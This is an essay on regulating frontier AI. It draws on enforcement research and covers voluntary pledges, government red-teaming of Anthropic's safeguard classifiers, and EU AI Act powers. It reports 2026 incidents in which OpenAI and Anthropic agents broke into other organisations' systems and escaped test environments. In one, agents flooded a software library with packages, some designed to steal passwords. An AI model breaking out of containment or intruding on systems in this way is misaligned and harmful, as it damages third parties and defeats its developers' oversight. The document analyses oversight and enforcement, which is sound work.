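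Neighbouring workplaces may have improved because they learned that OSHA was handing out penalties, as the paper mills did. Johnson tested whether managers were reading press releases to see what inspectors were looking for. If they were, the violations described there should have fallen most, but others fell at least as much. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces didn't improve where local trade unions were weak. The likely explanation is that employers feared what their own workers would do with the news. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, told the trade magazine Safety+Health that some employers may take a press release as a reminder to do the right thing and others may want to avoid an inspection, but that the outcome is the same.

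Publicity can also fail to change behavior. In 2011 the US Department of Education began publishing lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most. Baker's *Name and Shame* used the cutoff for these lists in much the same way and found no consistent effect on prices or enrollment. If applicants didn't react, a college had little reason to fear being listed. Both results suggest that publicity works when it reaches people who can act against the company.

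### Pledges and persuasion

The best-known study of an industry pledge covers Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers adopted in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common codes of conduct, but in its early years the programme had no real penalty for those that didn't. The study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members did not improve their environmental performance any faster than other chemical companies, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. Some companies seem to have joined for the reputation and left other members to make the improvements.

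*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when American industrial plants kept their commitments to find and correct their own violations of air pollution law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without being explicitly threatened. Plants that already had a poor record were less likely to follow through.

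The most useful evidence on persuasion comes from *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), which compared Australian nursing homes according to the attitudes of the inspectors who had visited them. Compliance improved where inspectors made their disapproval plain but treated managers with respect. It got worse where inspectors treated managers as bad people or were simply tolerant. These were small institutions that met their inspectors face to face, so the study provides little evidence of how a company with hundreds of lawyers would respond to the same treatment.

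### How far do the results carry over to AI?

A study of 217 paper mills is partly comparable to an industry of five to ten companies because the mills answered to 23 regulators, each with about nine mills on average. A mill manager needed to follow what happened to only a few neighbours, and frontier AI developers watch one another at least as closely. It is reasonable to expect that a regulator's first fine against one developer would make all of them think another fine more likely, and that letting an obvious violation pass would make them think it less likely.

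A mill presumably gains little by exceeding its limit for a month, so a fine of $48,000 on a neighbour can be enough to make it more careful. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, a developer stood to lose €900 million in sales from a 30-day test. A small fine would show that the regulator enforces its rules, but the developer could still find it cheaper to skip the test. The finding that small penalties work as well as large ones therefore probably applies to cheap precautions that managers have neglected, such as keeping proper logs of what an agent does, but not to a chief executive's deliberate decisions.

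Inspections alone may also do less to change large companies. Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections reduced injuries more in small plants than in large ones. *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Large firms may already have staff who track their safety problems, so an inspector has less to tell them. This may be less true of AI developers. If Virkkunen is right that they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, an outside evaluator could still tell them something new.

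Publicity works best when it tells people something new and those people have influence over the company. Few people outside Gainesville would have heard about the poultry plant without the press release, whereas reporters cover frontier developers every day. A regulator probably adds little by condemning an incident already in the news. It could add more by publishing something only it knows, such as the results of a test that the company failed. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. They might not use it, however, if they think the competitor is no safer.

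A more serious difference is that the older industries have settled standards. An OSHA inspector can see whether a guardrail is missing, and a mill's permit sets a numerical limit. AI developers have a few such clear duties, such as reporting an incident by a deadline, and the findings about inspections and fines should apply fairly well to those. But there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If a regulator fines a company over a disputed judgement, other companies may respond by preparing better arguments instead of taking more care.

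The older studies also measure mostly frequent, limited harms. A 9% reduction is valuable when it means 2.4 fewer serious injuries at a workplace, but a similar policy that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 9% would leave 91% of that risk in place.

A trial with more than 13,000 workplaces found a 3% reduction in injuries that narrowly missed statistical significance. There are far too few AI developers to measure an effect of that size among them.

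The paper mills show that an industry can report its own violations honestly, but regulators inspected each mill about once a year and people who lied risked prison. A regulator that relies on developers' own safety tests has less reason to trust the results if there are no regular inspections and no threat of prison for lying.

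## What has voluntary cooperation changed, and where has it failed?

The paper mills reported their pollution because the law required it, whereas frontier AI developers have volunteered most of what they have told governments since 2023, by making public pledges and by letting government testers examine models before release. The pledges got more attention, but the testing led to the clearest changes to safeguards.

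### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The other three commitments covered public reporting, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

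The White House set up no way to monitor these commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to determine which companies had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, using the White House's own wording, and gave a company one point for each promise that its published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every promise. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

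The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting commitments like these.

| Company | Share of promises met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
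| Apple | 13% |

The ranking is less interesting than the differences between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
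| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them, but few showed that they had done the work customers never see. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes fit only 17%.

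A zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for instance, got its point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

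The study can't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored these companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing roughly what the commitments described.

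Government testing is a more plausible example of real change. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both earned it by signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which didn't exist when they made the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of pledges was easier to check. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

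Many of the companies missed the deadline. Just after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep some part of the promise, among them Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed eleven published frameworks in March 2025, and xAI's was still a draft. A twelfth was published later. By November, eight of the twenty signatories had still published nothing, including all three Chinese companies (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

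Twelve out of twenty is a fairly good result for a pledge with no penalty for breaking it, but the Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The pledge more plausibly influenced companies that published theirs afterwards, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Naver and G42.

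*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so the standard is harsh. The study also looks only at what companies wrote down, and a company might do more or less than its framework promises. But even without borrowing from aviation or nuclear power, the companies could have promised much more. One that copied the best practice of its eleven peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

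All twelve scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This weakens the most important Seoul promise, to stop at a threshold, because a company that has described its threshold only as "severe" risk can always conclude that it hasn't reached it. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would decide.

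*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It judges that frontier developers' voluntary commitments are failing on four of six aspects of good governance and under strain on the other two, because the developers assess themselves by their own standards. It acknowledges, however, that several developers have delayed or restricted a release because of their own tests. Even a framework with vague thresholds can give people inside a company an argument for delaying a release. Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

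### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version relies more on disclosure, through Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

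There is a reasonable case for the change. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and may also leave the most dangerous models to less careful companies. A pledge the company would break under pressure is worth little, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest.

The case against the new condition is that it removes the pledge to pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to skip a safeguard. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader could ever have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this kind of clause could let standards slip across the industry.

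They had also complained that companies weakened their frameworks without explaining why, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic at least made its change in a published policy, so everyone could see what it had given up. But regulators could do nothing about it, because Anthropic had made the promise to the public, and no authority had approved the old version or had to approve the new one.

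### The White House Accord

The most recent pledge followed the agent incidents of summer 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fits on one page. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

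1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
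4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last three layers address a real gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that companies fell furthest behind the best of their peers on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose job was to manage risk. If all six signatories appoint an auditor and a board committee, most will have done something their frameworks did not promise.

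The Accord is also at least partly easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because it is clearer whether a company has an external auditor than whether it has done enough to "empower" a safety team. But Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges let the public verify what companies did, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

The text signed in September had no deadline and no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it also doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine, so six clean reports might each cover different things. The companies did promise to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. In October, Crowell & Moring's *White House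 Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) described the approach as light regulation, and Trump called it "self-policing".

Officials and the companies set some of the deadlines on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce how they would put the internal controls in place, all by the end of the year. They committed to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

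All these dates were still in the future at the time of the meeting, so by early December the Accord had produced a timetable but no safety change that an outsider could observe. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. The Super Intelligence Force was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February, which would be a good time to check whether the six had done what they agreed.

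The six don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which were among the first companies to sign the 2023 commitments, or any Chinese developer. Their absence matters less for an audit, which costs a large company little, than it would for a promise to delay a model.

### What government testers receive and what they have changed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed description of voluntary testing. Anthropic's work with the two government bodies began as occasional consultation and grew over about a year into regular testing at several stages of a model's development. Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of its safeguards before deployment. It also gave them several versions of its models, ranging from one with no safeguards to one with all of them on. Testers can use the unprotected version to measure how much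 the model could help a criminal if the safeguards failed, and compare that with how much it helps when they are working.

The testers also saw internal documents about how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, so they didn't have to spend time rediscovering this information. While testing, they could see the scores the safeguards gave each attempt. At critical times, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

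Much of this work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, a system that monitors for attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of it on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic says it patched some of them and made the system better at detecting others. After one finding exposed a family of weaknesses, the company restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only the attack the testers had demonstrated.

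This is a real safety change, made without an order or a fine. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking cooperative, but its account is specific and sometimes unflattering, describing several failures of the company's safeguards. Anthropic might have found some of the weaknesses without the government, because it also pays members of the public to report flaws. However, it credits the institutes with national security knowledge it lacked and with complex findings that took sustained work.

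It is less clear how much safer the models became. The testers kept finding new ways past the safeguards, including one that Anthropic was still working on when it published its account. Each repair presumably made attacks harder, but nobody has measured how many real attackers the repairs stopped.

The British institute seems to have kept this up better than the American one. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities, risks and test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. Anthropic had credited both institutes the year before. CAISI may have found nothing, its findings may have been secret, or the developers, who write the cards, may have left them out.

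UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, while AP puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. UK AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, so a developer that ignores one of its findings can expect ministers to hear about it. CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, in Transformer's view, but little influence over what the government does.

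CAISI also had trouble with its own government. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before release, which would have extended the arrangement beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week. The deletion left outsiders unable to look up what the companies had agreed to, though it doesn't prove that the agreements ended.

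Neither institute has a good way of testing agents yet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told AP that older methods looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still do something harmful along the way, so testers have to review every step it took. That requires more staff time and more access to the developer's records than a question-and-answer test does.

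### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, established the government's voluntary 30-day access to new models. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order left the details to a group led by the National Security Agency. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so developers don't need government permission to release a model, though some critics claim the framework now works like a licence.

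An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed after objections from the industry and from investors, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to an account cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed allowed 30 days. This looks like the joint bargaining that Scholz expected from well-organised firms, although a single account of private lobbying is weak evidence.

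A 90-day testing period may cost a developer much more than a 30-day one. Suppose a developer already spends a month on its own tests and launch preparations once a model is finished. Government testers could work during that month without delaying the release, but a 90-day period would delay it by 60 days. The imaginary developer in the earlier example, which earns €100 million a day and loses 30% of it while a release is late, would lose €1.8 billion. A company could therefore sincerely support the shorter period and still fight hard against the longer one.

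Even a short period has drawbacks for the company. A civilian institute can only report a problem it finds, but a security agency has powerful allies in government. Analysts quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, thought the new process could affect companies' release plans if the companies feared that officials would judge a model risky and delay it.

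Access just before release also comes too late for incidents during a developer's own testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A government tester who receives a model in the last 30 days before release cannot see what it did in training or earlier tests unless the developer chooses to share the records. Anthropic's arrangement with the two institutes was better in this respect because it gave them access at several stages of development.

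The framework stayed secret even after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then refused to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to hide the exact tests, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. It is less clear why the government should hide which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

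Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had also told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing, but outsiders no longer saw the results. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

OpenAI, by contrast, had discussed CAISI's importance with officials and published a proposal to give it more resources and responsibilities. Its position suggests that at least one leading developer could accept public reports from a competent government tester, though a cynic might say that the company preferred a tester with no power to one with close ties to the security services.

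### When developers cooperate

Several conditions made it easier for Anthropic to repair its safeguards. Changing a filter takes engineers' time, but Anthropic doesn't report delaying any release because of what the testers found. A successful attack is also hard to dispute when a tester can demonstrate it. A developer can more easily dispute a tester's judgment that a model poses an unacceptable risk, because it can interpret the evidence differently and its own framework may be vague enough to support either view.

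Both sides also wanted the classifiers to stop misuse. Anthropic would have been embarrassed if criminals had got past them, so a successful private attack by outsiders was useful to it. In this respect Anthropic was closer to Braithwaite's nursing home managers than to the company in Becker's model, though here the improvements were probably cheap.

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results, so cost is not the only factor in their decisions. They may have feared lawsuits or a scandal, or thought that releasing the model would be wrong. But the company could have changed its mind each time, and governments can't count on it making the same decision again, particularly if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

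Competition has less effect on pledges that companies can keep without losing much business. A company loses very few customers by publishing a safety framework, which may be why twelve companies did it even though eight others didn't. A company that pauses alone stands to lose much more. This difference is consistent with Anthropic continuing to test its safeguards with the government while giving up its unconditional promise to pause. No voluntary agreement so far has bound Anthropic's main competitors to pause as well.

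One weakness of voluntary reporting is that the company controls what outsiders learn. It decides which tests to describe in a system card and which findings to credit. If it doesn't mention an incident, a regulator may learn of it only from a journalist, as the European Commission did in some of the cases Virkkunen described.

Testers could reduce this problem by publishing their own findings, without the technical details, once the developer has had time to fix the flaws. A company that left an awkward result out of its system card would then risk having the tester reveal it. The United States wouldn't need a new law for this, because CAISI published its assessments until June 2026 and the officials who told it to stop could reverse that instruction.

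## What can the European Union compel, and what has it done so far?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order changes and take them off the market. A developer that refuses testing risks a fine, whereas CAISI and UK AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had only asked for information.

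The EU's powers come from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act applies to any company "placing on the market" a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the company is American or Chinese.

The Act calls such a company a provider. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on its model what the model can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack.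 Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these extra duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

The rules took effect in August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

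### From conversation to fine

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office and a company discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks, as "a first tool of choice". It held these talks throughout the year before its powers took effect, and planned to continue them afterwards. If they aren't enough, it can move on to the formal steps:

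| Step | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Nothing |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance, or its Scientific Panel makes a justified request | Documents the Act requires, and any other necessary information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access to the model, including source code |
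| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for new safeguards | Compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or obstructs any of the three formal steps above | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to the official text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and must warn the company about fines for false or incomplete answers. A company can let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they write.

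The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. It can ask the Commission to send a request if at least a third of its members agree, though the AI Office can refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. By a simple majority, the panel can also issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which is the main trigger for an evaluation mentioned in *Article 92*. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states have seats, before it evaluates a model.

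*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators much deeper access to a model than an ordinary customer has. They can examine its weights, inspect the computers that host it and change its internal state while it runs. They can have at least as much access as the company's own employees. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company can't learn the tests.

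The Commission may use outside experts for this work. It must consider any contracts they have had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent. Christoph observes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so checking for conflicts of interest could leave few to choose from.

Article 93 covers orders to change or withdraw a model. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU), but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To demand a new safeguard, the Commission seems to need an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. On a literal reading, the Commission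 could remove a model from the market more easily than it could make the company fix it, although a court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first. The Commission can also fine a company directly for breaching Article 55.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue in which the company may offer to reduce a systemic risk. Christoph explains that the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases. As in enforced self-regulation, the company designs the remedy and the Commission only has to judge it. The danger is that the Commission accepts a vague offer to finish the case.

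The implementing regulation also lets the Commission block a model temporarily, before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act. This partly answers the objection that a regulator playing tit-for-tat lets a company evade once before responding. But the power doesn't appear in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101 of the Act, so a company whose launch was blocked might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to create the power.

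### Fines and the right to a defence

Under *Article 101*, refusing to answer a request, giving misleading information and denying access to a model can each lead to a fine, even if the model is safe. The official text sets the same ceiling for all of these offences, 3% of turnover or €15 million, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. With a lower ceiling, a company might have found it cheaper to deny access than to reveal a serious breach. The maximum is only about 11 days of revenue for a large developer, though for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion.

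Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted if they agree not to share its contents. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds that providers have the procedural rights in an existing EU law on market surveillance of products.

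The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision, but it must impose any fine within five years of the end of the conduct. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A fine could therefore easily come after the company has released several more models. It might still influence how the company treats later models, but stopping a dangerous one would require the emergency power or Article 93.

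### What a company gets for signing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is a detailed guide to complying with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their legal duties, but they still have to obey the Act.

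Signing the Code has some practical advantages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. If the Commission fines a signatory, it has to take the company's commitments under the Code into account, presumably in the company's favour if the company has kept them.

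Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta is the best-known company that refused. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright.

According to Christoph, companies that don't sign the code of practice can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. The Commission can't fine them for refusing to sign, and the Act's requirements are the same for everyone. In Scholz's terms, firms that cooperate get lighter treatment, and his model suggests that how much lighter matters. Some extra paperwork is a small burden for a company as large as Meta, which still hadn't signed in May 2026.

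The Code could attract free riders, as Responsible Care did, but the chemical companies had no equivalent of the AI Office checking on them. A company that signed the Code and ignored its safety chapter would struggle to justify its conduct if the Commission requested documents. This safeguard depends on the Commission requesting them, and its promise to place greater trust in signatories could make it slower to do so.

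### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers and has dealt with the Office directly, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen confirmed on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, which fits this date. The legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but newspapers had been reporting the requests for three days by then.

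Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", so they were not formal decisions. Mondaq explains that a company can ignore a simple request about some of the AI systems the Office supervises, though it can be liable for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, and obliges the provider to answer. In practice, a company that didn't reply would probably get a second request before any fine, under the procedure Euractiv describes.

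Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. These questions are useful because much of this information is otherwise hidden from people outside the company.

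Other questions concerned copyright and training data. Many companies had published only a brief summary of their data or none at all. The Commission wrote to companies that hadn't published the required form or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

The Commission contacted more than 30 companies, but sources disagree on what it asked them. Euractiv and Mondaq give this number for the copyright requests alone. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman gave it for companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had received questions on safety, security or training. Mätzler's account may explain the difference. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55, which suggests that the Commission asked a large group about the basic duties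 and a smaller group about safety as well. Nobody has published the size of the smaller group. Virkkunen said that this group did not include some leading developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Companies that had ignored the AI Office got a formal request, which they could have avoided by talking to it. This choice of recipients follows responsive regulation.

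### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, including some from Chinese companies. News of an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, followed a few days later. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

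"Investigation" probably meant these requests, not a formal case. On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, and when Virkkunen told reporters about them in Lisbon, she said the Commission could still open investigations. ECO reports that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the reports didn't give the Commission a full picture.

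The Commission was therefore asking for a basic list of incidents three months after it gained the power to demand one. It had known of the problem since July because both companies had briefed it before its powers took effect, as a Reuters story in The Financial Express reported at the time. The Office may have delayed because it tried informal contact first, as it had said it would, or because the number of known incidents kept growing.

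No further step had become public by early December, whether an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures under Article 93 or a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the Act applies to companies that place models on the market. Lawyers quoted in coverage of the case argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

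Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing phase. But the official said the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This would stop a developer from escaping responsibility by describing a harmful model as a test. But Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, refers to placing a model on the market and doesn't mention a model's effects there. A developer could reasonably argue that an accident doesn't count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's position also means that the rules apply only after containment has failed, although good containment is what regulators most need to see before that happens.

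LawAI offers better legal arguments for applying the Act to the Hugging Face incident. The incident involved two OpenAI models, an internal one that the company didn't intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that if Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, OpenAI's report has to cover the internal model too, because a report that left out the model mainly responsible would be useless. Some legal scholars go further, arguing that any model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though the rules could not be enforced until its release.

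This leaves open what happens if only internal models are involved. Even if the Commission won a case over Hugging Face because of Sol, a developer could still claim that the Act does not cover a model it never sells. This gap could matter more if developers keep their most capable models for their own research.

Whether companies had to report the break-ins is a separate question. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical things, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code requires signatories to report them, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an earlier incident in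 which its agents flooded a software library with hundreds of packages, some of them designed to steal passwords. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

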